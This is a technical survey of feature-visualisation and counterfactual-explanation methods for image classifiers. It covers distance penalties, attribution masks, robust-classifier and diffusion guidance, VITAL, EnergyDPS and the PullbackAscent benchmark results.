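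Because λ weighs distance against the target's activation, it's unsurprising that the right value differs between networks. If one network's activations are ten times as large as another's, so are its distances, and λ must be a tenth as large to have the same effect. λ should also depend on the scale of the target unit. The 50-image test used different photographs and classes, but the target was always a class score, so the test doesn't show that one value also works for neurons. In their own experiments with a penalty in mixed3a, Hamblin and colleagues used 0.1 for single neurons and values up to 10 for class scores. It seems wise to search for λ again for each kind of target.

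Boreiko and colleagues avoid λ because it has no direct interpretation. They set a maximum distance ε and search for the most confident image within it. Their standard ε works for most images, but some need a larger one because the new class differs a lot in colour or shape. They suggest letting viewers adjust ε interactively. A fixed λ leaves more room for such differences, since images can move different distances under the same penalty weight.

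The sensitive region also complicates a standard check. Randomising a network's weights should change an explanation of it, but some attribution maps fail this test. Hamblin and colleagues accentuated a photograph of a junco, a small bird, towards its four highest-scoring classes while randomising more and more layers. The image first changed towards seemingly random targets, then stopped changing. Accentuation therefore depends on the trained weights. But they kept λ at 0.1 throughout and note that the penalty came to dominate, so the unchanged images may show only that 0.1 was too high for the randomised networks. Searching for λ again after each round of randomisation would be a fairer test.

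### Features the photograph doesn't contain

Even with a good layer and a good λ, accentuations are easy to misread, because a unit doesn't necessarily respond to whatever changes most. A photograph that already shows a perfect example of the feature barely changes, since there is little left to improve, while one without the feature can change a great deal.

Hamblin and colleagues demonstrate this with the class scores that the iguana photograph lowers most, one of which is "school bus". The accentuation gives the iguana features of a school bus. A viewer could easily conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the animal, although the photograph had lowered that score.

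The objective makes this unavoidable. Adding 50 to the school-bus score of every possible image would leave the gradient unchanged, so every step and the finished picture would also be the same. An accentuation depends on how the response can rise from the photograph, not directly on its starting level. Displaying the original score next to the picture would reveal the problem in the school-bus example, but it wouldn't help when a unit responds strongly to one corner of a photograph and the optimiser also alters the rest.

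Hamblin and colleagues therefore use an attribution map as a mask that shows the accentuation only where the original photograph supported the response.

An ordinary heatmap would not work as a mask, because programs usually rescale each map by its own values. The strongest spot gets the brightest colour even if it is very weak. A photograph full of bananas and one without any can then have similar maps for "banana". Hamblin and colleagues rescale across a whole set of photographs instead. They compute the unit's map for each one, pool all the values into a single list, and choose two percentiles, p₁ and p₂. If P₁ and P₂ are the values at those percentiles, a region with attribution u gets the visibility

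N(u) = 0 if u ≤ P₁
N(u) = (u − P₁) / (P₂ − P₁) if P₁ < u < P₂
N(u) = 1 if u ≥ P₂

The program then enlarges this coarse grid to the size of the picture.

Suppose P₁ is 0.2 and P₂ is 1.0. A banana with an attribution of 0.8 is then 75% visible. If the highest school-bus attribution anywhere in the iguana picture is 0.15, the mask hides the whole picture, whereas ordinary rescaling would turn that 0.15 into a 1. The user chooses both percentiles. With a higher p₁, a region needs a higher attribution before any of it appears, and p₂ sets the point at which it is fully visible.

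### What the mask takes over from the attribution method

The mask solves the school-bus problem as long as the attribution values are right. Any attribution method can supply them. For a channel, Hamblin and colleagues use its activation at each position. These values are hard to get wrong because they are the channel's response itself, but each position covers a fairly large patch of the photograph.

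A class score has no such grid, so for their misclassified photographs they used Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method. Grad-CAM takes the channels B_k of a late layer and gives each a single coefficient α_k, the average gradient of the score over all positions in that channel. The map is

ReLU(Σ_k α_k B_k)

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, showed that such maps can highlight parts of an image that the network cannot use. They trained a network similar to VGG16 with some connections permanently set to zero, so that the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows could not affect its output. The network still reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. They also made two sets of 100 images. Each image has one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the unused strip.

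On average, the strip accounted for about 22% of the Grad-CAM map's Euclidean norm. A uniform map would have scored 49%, so Grad-CAM did favour the part that the network used, but the correct figure was zero. The error occurs because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single coefficient for the whole image. If fur in the upper part raises the score, the fur channel gets a high coefficient, and the map highlights fur at the bottom too.

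Random crops could make this worse for accentuation. They move and enlarge parts of the photograph, so some of the bottom rows would end up where they can affect this network's output. The optimiser would then alter an animal that had no influence on the original output, and a Grad-CAM mask might leave the alteration visible.

HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies every position by its own gradient, highlighted nothing in the strip. But it also left the bottom 61% of the image blank, although the unused strip covered only 24%, so as a mask it would have hidden regions that did influence the network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues built an unusual network to make the error measurable, so their figures don't give an error rate for InceptionV1, though Grad-CAM calculates its coefficients the same way in that network.

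Even a perfect map would not show which details the optimiser exaggerated and which it added. It can establish that the iguana's back mattered for "terrapin", but within that visible region the optimiser may have both exaggerated existing scales and added the edge of a shell. The viewer has to compare the result with the original photograph to tell these changes apart.

### Misclassified photographs and spurious features

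Masked accentuations are most naturally used to explain misclassifications. When InceptionV1 labels a barber shop as a truck, "truck" is its highest class score, so the target is unlikely to be as unrelated to the photograph as the school bus was to the iguana. The mask shows which regions supported the wrong label, and the accentuation suggests how to interpret them. For example, the curtain came to look like the side of a truck, and the arrows came to look like a chainsaw. A heatmap alone might have marked the same curtain without showing its connection to trucks.

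Boreiko and colleagues show one way to confirm such an explanation. When they changed photographs towards "granny smith", a type of apple, text-like marks kept appearing. They found watermarks on 90 of the roughly 1,300 training images for the class, 53 of them from the same stock-photo agency. They then added an imitation of that agency's watermark to the test images. For an ordinary ResNet50, the share of "granny smith" answers that were correct fell from 90% to 53%. A similar test for the barber shop would be to paste its curtain into other photographs and check the truck score.

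The watermark is a spurious feature, one that appears with a class in the training data but has nothing to do with the object. Boreiko and colleagues found another when they changed a photograph of a coral reef. Moving it towards "tiger shark" produced a shark, but moving it towards "white shark" produced a grid. Many training photographs of white sharks show parts of the diver's protective cage.

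The original photograph contained neither the text nor the grid. The search revealed both because it could add things that were missing from the photograph, which a strong distance penalty discourages. The mask would probably have hidden the grid as well, since nothing in the reef is likely to have strongly supported "white shark". Hamblin and colleagues concede that this conflicts with their penalty, since a visualisation may have to depart from the original image to reveal spurious features.

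When the network mistakes a photograph containing a cage for a white shark, the penalty and the mask are useful because the accentuation should exaggerate the cage. Someone looking for unknown spurious features would do better to lower λ, remove the mask and start from many unrelated photographs. A grid that kept appearing would then be a clue to such a feature, but would reveal little about any one photograph.

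## Realism from robust networks, diffusion models and reference images

Frequency weights, crops and distance penalties depend on a designer's idea of what an unnatural change looks like. Other researchers rely on data instead, by training the studied network differently, using a second network trained on photographs to shape the changes, or copying statistics from real images. The resulting pictures can look very natural, but each approach adds information that an ordinary classifier and a single photograph don't supply.

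### Networks trained to resist adversarial examples

Adversarial training slightly changes each training photograph in the way that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the changed photograph correctly. This makes the network's answers stable under small perturbations that would cause an ordinary network to misclassify the photograph.

According to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), raising a class score in a robustly trained network, unlike in an ordinary one, adds meaningful features of that class to an image. Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019) used this effect to build a set of image tools in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. With one robust classifier per dataset and plain gradient steps, they turned horses into zebras, filled in missing parts of photographs and converted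 sketches into pictures. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that the internal features of robust networks, as well as their class scores, can be visualised and manipulated directly.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, ran ascent from photographs on three kinds of network. They required only that the image stay within a distance of 40 from the photograph, with pixel values between 0 and 1. In a 224-pixel image, that allows a typical change of about 0.10 per value, about 16 times the distortion in Szegedy and colleagues' adversarial examples. The ordinary network's images became grainy, while those of the adversarially trained network began to resemble the target class.

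The third network used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over noisy copies of the image:

f̂(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

where ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. Kaur and colleagues estimated the gradient from 20 noisy copies at a time. At σ = 0.5 the images again resembled the target class, so the effect isn't peculiar to adversarial training. Larger values of σ tended to produce one coherent object, and smaller ones scattered pieces.

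Feature Accentuation also averages over noisy copies, but its noise is 25 times weaker. Kaur and colleagues' network had also been trained on noisy photographs, so their result doesn't show that stronger noise would be enough for an ordinary network.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation. Natural photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. One can picture them as a thin curved surface, or manifold. Moving along it turns one plausible image into another, and moving off it produces something that isn't a plausible image. At any photograph, the gradient splits into two perpendicular parts:

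∇f = ∇_on f + ∇_off f

Weak random noise with standard deviation σ changes the response by an expected squared amount of σ²‖∇f‖². The part of the noise that points off the manifold accounts for σ²‖∇_off f‖² of this. The ratio between the two is

‖∇_off f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

which is also the share of the gradient that points off the manifold. A network that hardly reacts to off-manifold noise must therefore have a gradient that runs almost entirely along the manifold, and a small step along that gradient leads to another plausible image.

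Robust training doesn't explicitly use the manifold, so it isn't obvious why it should produce such a network. Srinivas and colleagues consider training that adds a penalty λ‖∇f‖² to the classification error. The penalty splits into an on-manifold and an off-manifold part. The on-manifold part of the network's gradient is necessary to tell classes apart, but the off-manifold part doesn't help classify the training photographs, so training can shrink it without increasing the classification error.

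Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, fit this account. With little or no robust training, ResNet18 networks reacted more to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. Stronger robust training at first reduced only the off-manifold reaction, and the gradients came to resemble the directions that would make the image more probable under a generative model. Beyond a certain strength, the on-manifold reaction also fell, accuracy dropped steeply, and the resemblance declined, so more robustness doesn't always mean clearer pictures. Srinivas and colleagues concede that they have no rigorous proof that robust training must behave this way.

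A robust network can produce images from only a photograph and a target, without a second network. But these images show what the robust network responds to, and an ordinary network may respond to different things. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) searched for images that a robust vision transformer assigns to a class with high confidence but an ordinary transformer of the same design does not. The results kept the object's shape but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces with little texture. The ordinary network's confidence in the class dropped to zero, although a person could still recognise the object.

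### Guiding a diffusion model from the photograph

A generative model can be used to explain an ordinary network without modifying that network, by restricting the changes made to the image. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each of many steps.

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, alter a photograph with such a model until a classifier assigns it to a chosen class. Their method, DVCE, works as follows:

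1. The program adds noise to the photograph, but only up to step 100 of 200. This late start preserves much of the photograph's structure.
2. At each denoising step, the diffusion model estimates what the clean image will look like, and the classifier processes this estimate.
3. The program computes g_c, the direction that most increases the log-probability of the chosen class, and g_d, the direction that most increases the distance from the photograph. The distance is the sum of absolute pixel differences, which favours changes in few places.
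4. It scales both directions to length 1 and moves the image along 0.1·g_c − 0.15·g_d while removing some noise.

Scaling both directions prevents a classifier with large gradients from having more influence than one with small gradients, so Augustin and colleagues could use the same two weights for all images and classifiers. This avoids the search for λ that Feature Accentuation requires.

These steps work for robust classifiers. With Swin, an ordinary transformer, the photograph hardly changed at all, because the diffusion model didn't prevent adversarial changes. DVCE therefore adds a robust classifier for such cases. Let v be the ordinary classifier's gradient and w the robust classifier's. If the angle between them is at most 30°, the program uses w. Otherwise it moves w to the edge of a 30° cone around v, which gives the direction

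u = cos 30° · v/‖v‖ + sin 30° · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

where w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to v. Since cos 30° is about 0.87, a small step along u raises the ordinary classifier's log-probability 87% as fast as the steepest step of equal length. The new direction therefore still serves the classifier under study. But its other component comes from a different network that has also learned the ImageNet classes. Since v alone produced hardly any visible change, much of what a viewer sees probably depends on this second classifier.

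Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with the sparse pixel-space method of Boreiko and colleagues and with Blended Diffusion, an earlier editing method built on the same diffusion model. Twenty people judged the pictures:

| Measure | DVCE | Boreiko and colleagues | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower means closer to real photographs) | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Mean confidence in the chosen class | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.825 |
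| Sum of absolute pixel differences | 12,799 | 5,139 | 35,678 |
| People saw meaningful features of the class | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| People found the image realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| People found the change subtle | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

Blended Diffusion's high realism score is less impressive because people could call an image realistic even if it didn't show the chosen class. All these figures come from a robust ResNet50, for which DVCE doesn't need the cone. For Swin and two other ordinary networks, Augustin and colleagues show example images where the changes are visible and fit the chosen class.

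### DiG-IN: searching among a generator's images

DiG-IN does not require a robust classifier. It uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, and adds no randomness after the initial noise. The final image therefore depends only on that noise and on the numbers that represent the text at each step. DiG-IN adjusts these numbers by gradient steps rather than adjusting the pixels directly, so every candidate image is one that Stable Diffusion can generate.

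To explain a given photograph, it must first find settings that reproduce it. This takes a caption, which another model writes. The program then puts the new class name into the caption, so a caption about a dog on a beach becomes one about a cat there. From there it looks for an image x that maximises

log p(y | x) − d(x, x₀)

where p(y | x) is the studied classifier's probability for the new class y. The distance d counts only changes outside the object, which a segmentation model outlines. The dog may change completely, while changes to the beach incur a penalty.

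Augustin and colleagues asked people to compare DiG-IN's results with DVCE's on randomly selected photographs. People preferred DiG-IN in 59.5% of cases and DVCE in 18.1%, and rated the rest equal. They called 76.0% of DiG-IN's images realistic and 40.4% of DVCE's. They saw meaningful features of the new class in 81.3% of DiG-IN's images and 63.7% of DVCE's.

The same search can explain a single neuron, and Augustin and colleagues used it on neurons in the last layer before the class scores. One of their two methods shows what a neuron responds to in general. They used a vision-language model to list the objects in the training photographs that activate the neuron most, generated pictures of those objects, and started the search from the best one. Four neurons of a large ResNet variant all responded to water, but each responded most strongly to a different kind and only weakly to the pictures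 made for the other three.

Their "neuron counterfactuals" start from a real photograph, so they are input-conditioned. The program raises or lowers one neuron's activation and reverses the distance term, so that it protects the object and lets the background change. Raising one neuron that matters to a ResNet50's "fiddler crab" score added sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. The network's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed dramatically, although the crab stayed nearly the same. The same happened with dry grass for a "prairie chicken" neuron.

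Earlier work had already labelled these neurons as responding to backgrounds. Protecting the object would be risky for a neuron without such a label, because the search could change only the background even if the neuron responded to the animal's legs.

### VITAL: matching activations to real images

Real photographs can also make visualisations more realistic without a generative model. *VITAL* starts from random noise and changes the image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real images, instead of maximising an activation. For a class score, the real images are 50 random training photographs of that class. For an inner unit, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most.

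The comparison uses sort-matching. Suppose a channel has four positions, with the values (3, 0, 9, 1) for the generated image and (2, 5, 0, 1) for a real one:

1. Sort the real values to get (0, 1, 2, 5).
2. Rank the generated values. The 0 is the smallest, followed by the 1, the 3 and the 9.
3. Give each position the real value of the same rank. The targets are then (2, 0, 5, 1).
4. Average the squared differences: ((3 − 2)² + 0² + (9 − 5)² + 0²) / 4 = 4.25.

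Gradient steps therefore lower the 9 towards 5 and the 3 towards 2. Comparing the unsorted lists would instead push the 9 towards 0 and the 0 towards 5, which would copy the layout of the real image. With 50 real images, the program sorts each list and averages the 50 values at each rank.

This makes it hard for a pattern to spread across the whole image. Activation maximisation might set all four values in the channel to 9, because each 9 raises the average. Sort-matching would lower all four, three of them to 2 or less, because the real image has only one high value.

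Matching distributions can add irrelevant content to the images generated for inner units. For example, if a unit responds to animals' ears, most of its 50 patches may also contain grass, and the generated image would then include grass. *VITAL* therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method, computes these scores by dividing the unit's response backwards among the activations of earlier layers. A grass channel that contributes little to the ear unit gets a low score.

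*VITAL* reports large improvements over MACO. The table shows how often the studied network assigned the generated image to the intended class, and how often CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, did:

| Network and judge | Real photographs | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, judged by itself | – | 29.4% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, judged by CLIP | 69.1% | 12.9% | 66.6% |
| ViT-L-32, judged by itself | – | 24.9% | 89.6% |
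| ViT-L-32, judged by CLIP | 65.8% | 17.5% | 56.0% |

MACO's scores depend heavily on the set-up. Its images did far better in Fel and colleagues' own test, which used a different ResNet and a different judge.

In one study, 58 people rated how well pictures matched a class name or a set of real patches, and described other pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. Another 42 people saw visualisations and predicted how covering part of an image would affect a unit. For inner units, they were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with Fourier images. The gap is smaller than in the classifier tests, perhaps because the questions were easy to answer with any of these pictures.

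Other tests in *VITAL* show how much the real images contribute. When the real images included 20 photographs from other classes, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. ResNet50, the network being studied, still gave the intended class 99.9% of the time, so its answers did not show that the pictures had become much worse.

Relevance scores can also change a class picture. They reduced the picture for "agaric", a type of mushroom, to the cap and its colouring. *VITAL* describes this as a trade-off, because people find whole objects easier to understand. So a picture of a complete mushroom may include a stem that hardly affects the network's score.

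### EnergyDPS: natural images weighted by activation

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that no single picture can represent a feature. Let p be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the feature's activation. They look for a new distribution q whose images have an average activation of at least m, but which otherwise differs from p as little as possible. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

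minimise KL(q‖p) subject to E_q[s(x)] ≥ m

The solution is

q(x) = p(x)·e^(βs(x)) / Z

where β ≥ 0 depends on m, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β = 0.5 and two images are equally probable under p, one with an activation of 10 becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as one with an activation of 6. An image that would almost never occur in nature stays improbable unless its activation is very high.

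EnergyDPS draws approximate samples from q. It starts a diffusion model from pure noise and, at each step, pushes the sample in the direction that raises s for the estimated clean image. DVCE guides its images in much the same way but, unlike EnergyDPS, uses a photograph and a robust classifier.

In one example, samples with moderate activation showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court. At higher activations, a tennis ball appeared and the surroundings varied more. A method that returns only the image with the highest activation would not have shown the court.

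Zhou and colleagues tested 100 random features of DINOv3, a recent vision network, extracted with a variant of a sparse autoencoder. They tuned each method to reach a similar activation. Four people then rated sets of four images, without knowing which method had produced them, on a scale from 1 to 4 for how clearly the images shared a concept. The average ratings were 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that activates the feature. The raters differed a lot. One gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. The comparison did not include VITAL.

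VITAL and EnergyDPS describe a unit over a set of images, so neither can show what the unit responds to in one particular photograph. Zhou and colleagues tried adding a pull towards a chosen image. At roughly equal activation, a stronger pull made the samples reconstruct that image and suppressed the variation due to the feature, which they regard as a distortion. Someone explaining one photograph wants the samples to stay close to it, but too strong a pull hides the unit's preference, as too large a λ does.

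### Where a realistic detail comes from

The methods draw on very different outside knowledge:

| Method | Starts from a given photograph? | What it uses besides the studied network |
|---|---|---|
| Ascent in a robust network | Yes | Nothing, but the studied network needs special training |
| DVCE | Yes | A diffusion model trained on ImageNet and, for ordinary networks, a robust classifier |
| DiG-IN | Yes for counterfactuals, no for general neuron pictures | Stable Diffusion, captions or object names, a segmentation model |
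| VITAL | No | 50 real images or patches |
| EnergyDPS | No | A diffusion model trained on ImageNet |

The main objection to generative models is that they can add details that the studied network never responded to. *VITAL* calls this a key drawback, and Hamblin and colleagues avoid such models for the same reason. The objection applies especially to DiG-IN because its caption already names the new class, so Stable Diffusion can produce a cat before the classifier has any influence. Augustin and colleagues found that classifiers often gave these initial images low confidence. The later search must therefore have added something that the classifier needed, but a viewer can't tell it apart from the rest of the cat.

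DVCE partly avoids this problem. Its diffusion model was trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels, so Augustin and colleagues argue that all class-specific features come from the classifier. This is a good reason to prefer such a model to one trained with labels. But a diffusion model can learn what dogs look like without labels. If the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards a snout, the diffusion model may add eyes and ears that had no effect on the score. When DVCE is applied to an ordinary network, the robust classifier may also introduce class features.

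Zhou and colleagues have a more general reply, which is that hand-made regularisers are priors too. Maximising s(x) − λR(x) gives the same image as finding the peak of

e^(s(x)) · e^(−λR(x))

The second factor acts as a prior that makes images with a large penalty R improbable. Every method has to choose some prior. In Feature Accentuation, R is the distance from the photograph in an early layer, so the prior favours images that this layer processes similarly to the photograph.

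The argument is correct, but priors differ in how much they can add to a picture. A smoothness penalty may blur a crab's shell, but unlike a model trained on photographs, it contains no information about claws. The training data also matter. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on faces, an automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They conclude that the pictures should be interpreted relative to the chosen prior, and they note that a natural-image prior may hide unnatural patterns that the network responds to.

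Adversarial patterns, for example, excite the unit, so a picture without them leaves out part of the unit's behaviour. This omission is acceptable for someone studying how the network handles ordinary photographs, but not for someone looking for its weaknesses.

A realistic picture is best treated as a hypothesis to test on the studied network. The fiddler crab pictures come close to such a test, because the network's confidence changed as the sand appeared and disappeared. Augustin and colleagues also started from a photograph of a fireboat and increased the activation along a direction that earlier work had linked to the class "great white shark". The water surface changed, the boat remained visible, and the classifier's prediction became "great white shark". Stable Diffusion could easily have added a shark but did not, so the classifier must have responded to the water.

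## PullbackAscent: a few steps along the pullback

PullbackAscent alters a photograph in about five steps. It differs from plain ascent only in the direction of each step, for which Satkiewicz and colleagues use a softened pullback instead of the gradient. It uses no frequency weights, random crops, distance penalty or second network.

A pullback treats the network as a linear map that holds for one photograph. A ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it, so it multiplies the input by a gate of 1 or 0. If the gates keep the values they have for this photograph, only multiplications by weights remain. Apart from constants, these combine into a single weight vector, ν_v(x), with one entry per pixel value:

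f_v(x) = ν_v(x) · x

In a ReLU network this vector equals the gradient, so it is just as noisy. SoftPullback makes the gates gradual in the backward pass only, so the network's outputs don't change. A ReLU with input z gets the gate Φ(z/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, rising smoothly from 0 to 1, and τ, normally 0.6, sets how gradual the rise is. A ReLU whose input is slightly below zero therefore still contributes to the picture.

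### Why one pass may show only part of a feature

The soft gate estimates how often a ReLU would be open for images close to the photograph. Multiplying these estimates across layers gives the correct average only if the gates open independently. Suppose a feature depends on two ReLUs in succession, each open for half of the nearby images. Both are open for a quarter of those images if they open independently, but for half if they always open together. SoftPullback uses a quarter in either case, so it can show a feature at half its proper strength.

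Satkiewicz and colleagues expect this to matter most in transformers. Self-attention combines information from different patches using weights that depend on the whole image, and layer normalisation rescales each number according to the others around it. The pullback keeps the attention weights and scaling factors at their values for the photograph. If the network mostly attends to the background in that photograph, a single pass carries the target's direction mostly to the background.

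An earlier version of their paper illustrates this with the Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT). The heatmap from one pullback often highlighted the background, while the heatmap from two successive pullbacks showed coherent features of the target class. They suggest that the first pullback mainly shifts the network's attention. PullbackAscent takes the same approach with every network. It moves the image slightly, lets the gates and attention weights change, and computes a new pullback.

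### The algorithm

Starting from the seed image x₀, the program repeats three operations:

1. It runs the current image through the network and computes the SoftPullback of the target.
2. It divides the SoftPullback by its length, which gives a direction of length 1.
3. It moves the image 20 units in that direction.

In one formula, with ν̃_v for the SoftPullback and α = 20,

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · ν̃_v(x_t) / ‖ν̃_v(x_t)‖

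The number of steps, K, is usually five. A viewer can look at the final image or at the difference x_K − x₀, which serves as a signed heatmap. The baseline, GradientAscent, is the same except that it uses ∇f_v(x_t) instead of ν̃_v(x_t).

Satkiewicz and colleagues use a network of two ReLUs to explain soft gates, and with some numbers it also shows what recomputing adds. The score is

s(x) = ReLU(w₁ · x) + ReLU(w₂ · x)

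Suppose w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, and the photograph gives unit 1 an input of 1 and unit 2 an input of −0.3. Unit 2 is therefore off, so the score is 1 and the gradient is w₁.

The soft gates are Φ(1/0.6) = 0.952 and Φ(−0.3/0.6) = 0.309, so the SoftPullback is 0.952w₁ + 0.309w₂. With a step length of 1, that is just enough to switch on unit 2. In the next step its gate is 0.505, and its input rises much faster:

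| Image | Input to unit 1 | Input to unit 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1.00 | −0.30 | 1.00 |
| PullbackAscent, one step | 1.95 | 0.01 | 1.96 |
| PullbackAscent, two steps | 2.84 | 0.46 | 3.30 |
| GradientAscent, one step | 2.00 | −0.30 | 2.00 |
| GradientAscent, two steps | 3.00 | −0.30 | 3.00 |

GradientAscent is slightly ahead after one step because the gradient is the steepest direction at the photograph. But it never switches on unit 2, however many steps it takes, because w₂ doesn't contribute to the gradient while that unit's gate is closed. PullbackAscent starts slightly behind, but it switches on unit 2 and can then use both units.

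The example also shows the method's main risk. Unit 2 contributed nothing to the photograph's score, yet w₂ is clearly visible in the altered image. This is helpful if w₂ belongs to a larger feature that the photograph shows faintly, but misleading if the photograph doesn't contain it. The gate reduces this risk when a unit is far below its threshold. If the input to unit 2 were −3, its gate would be less than one millionth, and the first step would practically ignore the unit. But later steps start from an altered image, where other units may have moved closer to their thresholds.

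### How large the changes are

A step of length 20 is spread over many values, so the typical change to each is small. The demonstration page *Excitation Pullbacks*, named after an earlier form of the method, converts every image to 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for these networks. One step changes the 150,528 values of such an image by a root-mean-square of 20/√150,528, or about 0.052. Five steps in exactly the same direction would give 0.26, and the total would be smaller if the direction changed along the way.

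How visible a change of 0.26 is depends on how the program scales its input. If it uses the standard ImageNet preprocessing, which divides each colour value by its standard deviation (about 0.226 on a scale from 0 to 1), the largest typical change is 0.058, or 15 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. This is about nine times the distortion in Szegedy and colleagues' adversarial examples and a little over half of what Kaur and colleagues allowed. If the changes are confined to a tenth of the values, those values change by about 47 steps, which is easy to see.

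GradientAscent takes steps of the same length, so a difference between the two methods' pictures can't come from a larger budget.

### The benchmark

Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs and three networks. ResNet50 and VGG11 are convolutional networks with ReLUs, and PVT is a transformer whose gates are gradual even in the forward pass. In PVT, the pullback differs from the gradient even before any softening, because the pullback leaves out how the gates change with the image.

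They compared gradients with pullbacks in four pairs:

- the plain gradient and SoftPullback, each of which needs one backward pass
- GradientAscent and PullbackAscent
- SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and SmoothPullback, which averages SoftPullbacks in the same way
- FusionGrad, which also adds noise to the network's weights, and its counterpart FusionPullback

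The main results come from five metrics, all of which score the output as a heatmap. For the two ascents, they therefore score the difference x_K − x₀, not the altered photograph itself.

Infidelity measures how well the heatmap predicts the effect of damaging the image. The program replaces square patches with random values, and I is the resulting change to the pixels. The heatmap e predicts that the score will fall by e · I. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

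(e · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²

If the predicted fall in the score is 1.5 and the actual fall is 2, the error is 0.25. Satkiewicz and colleagues rescale each heatmap before the comparison, so only its pattern matters. They put the most weight on this metric because it accounts for whether pixels become lighter or darker, and because pixels in a photograph form edges and textures together.

Focus uses mosaics of several photographs and measures the fraction of the heatmap that lies on the tiles showing the target class. Usually half of the tiles show that class, so a uniform heatmap scores 0.5.

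Faithfulness Correlation also alters patches, and measures whether those with higher values in the heatmap change the score more. Monotonicity Correlation sorts the pixel values by their importance in the heatmap, alters them group by group, and measures whether the more important groups affect the score more. Max Sensitivity is the largest change in the heatmap, relative to its own size, when the photograph changes very slightly. Low values are better for Infidelity and Max Sensitivity, and high values are better for the other three.

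For every photograph, Satkiewicz and colleagues subtracted the gradient method's score from the pullback method's score. They resampled the 1,000 differences 10,000 times to obtain a 95% confidence interval for the average difference. Three networks, four pairs and five metrics gave 60 comparisons. The whole interval favoured the pullback in 46 comparisons and the gradient in 7. The other 7 intervals included zero.

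### Infidelity and Focus

These are the average scores at the default settings:

| Network and metric | Gradient | SoftPullback | GradientAscent | PullbackAscent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Infidelity | 83.3 | 6.0 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| ResNet50, Focus | 0.634 | 0.746 | 0.584 | 0.726 |
| VGG11, Infidelity | 100.1 | 16.3 | 18.5 | 5.6 |
| VGG11, Focus | 0.544 | 0.614 | 0.556 | 0.623 |
| PVT, Infidelity | 8.9 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
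| PVT, Focus | 0.557 | 0.617 | 0.550 | 0.554 |

Infidelity depends on the scale of a network's scores, so only figures for the same network can be compared. PullbackAscent has the lowest Infidelity of the benchmarked methods on each network. GradientAscent's is higher by a factor of 5.5 on ResNet50, 3.3 on VGG11 and 2.8 on PVT.

The source of the improvement differs between networks. On ResNet50, almost all of it comes from soft gates, since SoftPullback achieves nearly the same improvement in one pass. VGG11 needs both soft gates and several steps. On PVT, taking several steps matters more than soft gates, since even GradientAscent has a lower Infidelity than SoftPullback. This fits the expectation that a single pass works less well when units depend strongly on one another.

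The scores also change with the softness of the gates, as they should if softness is the cause. SoftPullback's Infidelity on ResNet50 is 6.0 with τ = 0.6 for the ReLUs, and rises to 7.8 at τ = 0.4 and 25.5 at τ = 0.3, towards the plain gradient's 83.3. PullbackAscent's rises less, from 5.4 at τ = 0.6 to 8.4 at τ = 0.3.

The Focus results are weaker. All 12 intervals favour pullbacks, but the average difference between the two ascents on PVT is only 0.0036, with an interval from 0.0003 to 0.0069. This counts as one of the 46 improvements, although it is too small to notice in practice. Satkiewicz and colleagues did not adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons, so a few differences this small could be due to chance, though the large differences in Infidelity could not.

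Max Sensitivity may be the measure that best shows why plain ascent is a poor explanation. GradientAscent scores 1.27 on ResNet50, close to the roughly 1.41 that two unrelated patterns of equal size would score, so photographs that look identical to a person can produce almost unrelated results. PullbackAscent scores 0.24 on ResNet50 and 0.39 on VGG11. On PVT it scores 0.86, which is better than GradientAscent's 1.24 but still far from stable.

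### Where gradients score better

Five of the seven losses are in Monotonicity Correlation, and five of the seven are in the pairs that average over noise. On VGG11 and PVT, ordinary SmoothGrad has the best Monotonicity Correlation of any method tested. This makes some sense because averaging gradients over noisy copies already softens the gates, since a ReLU that is open for 30% of the copies contributes 30% of its weight. SmoothPullback softens the gates and then also averages, so it may have little left to gain.

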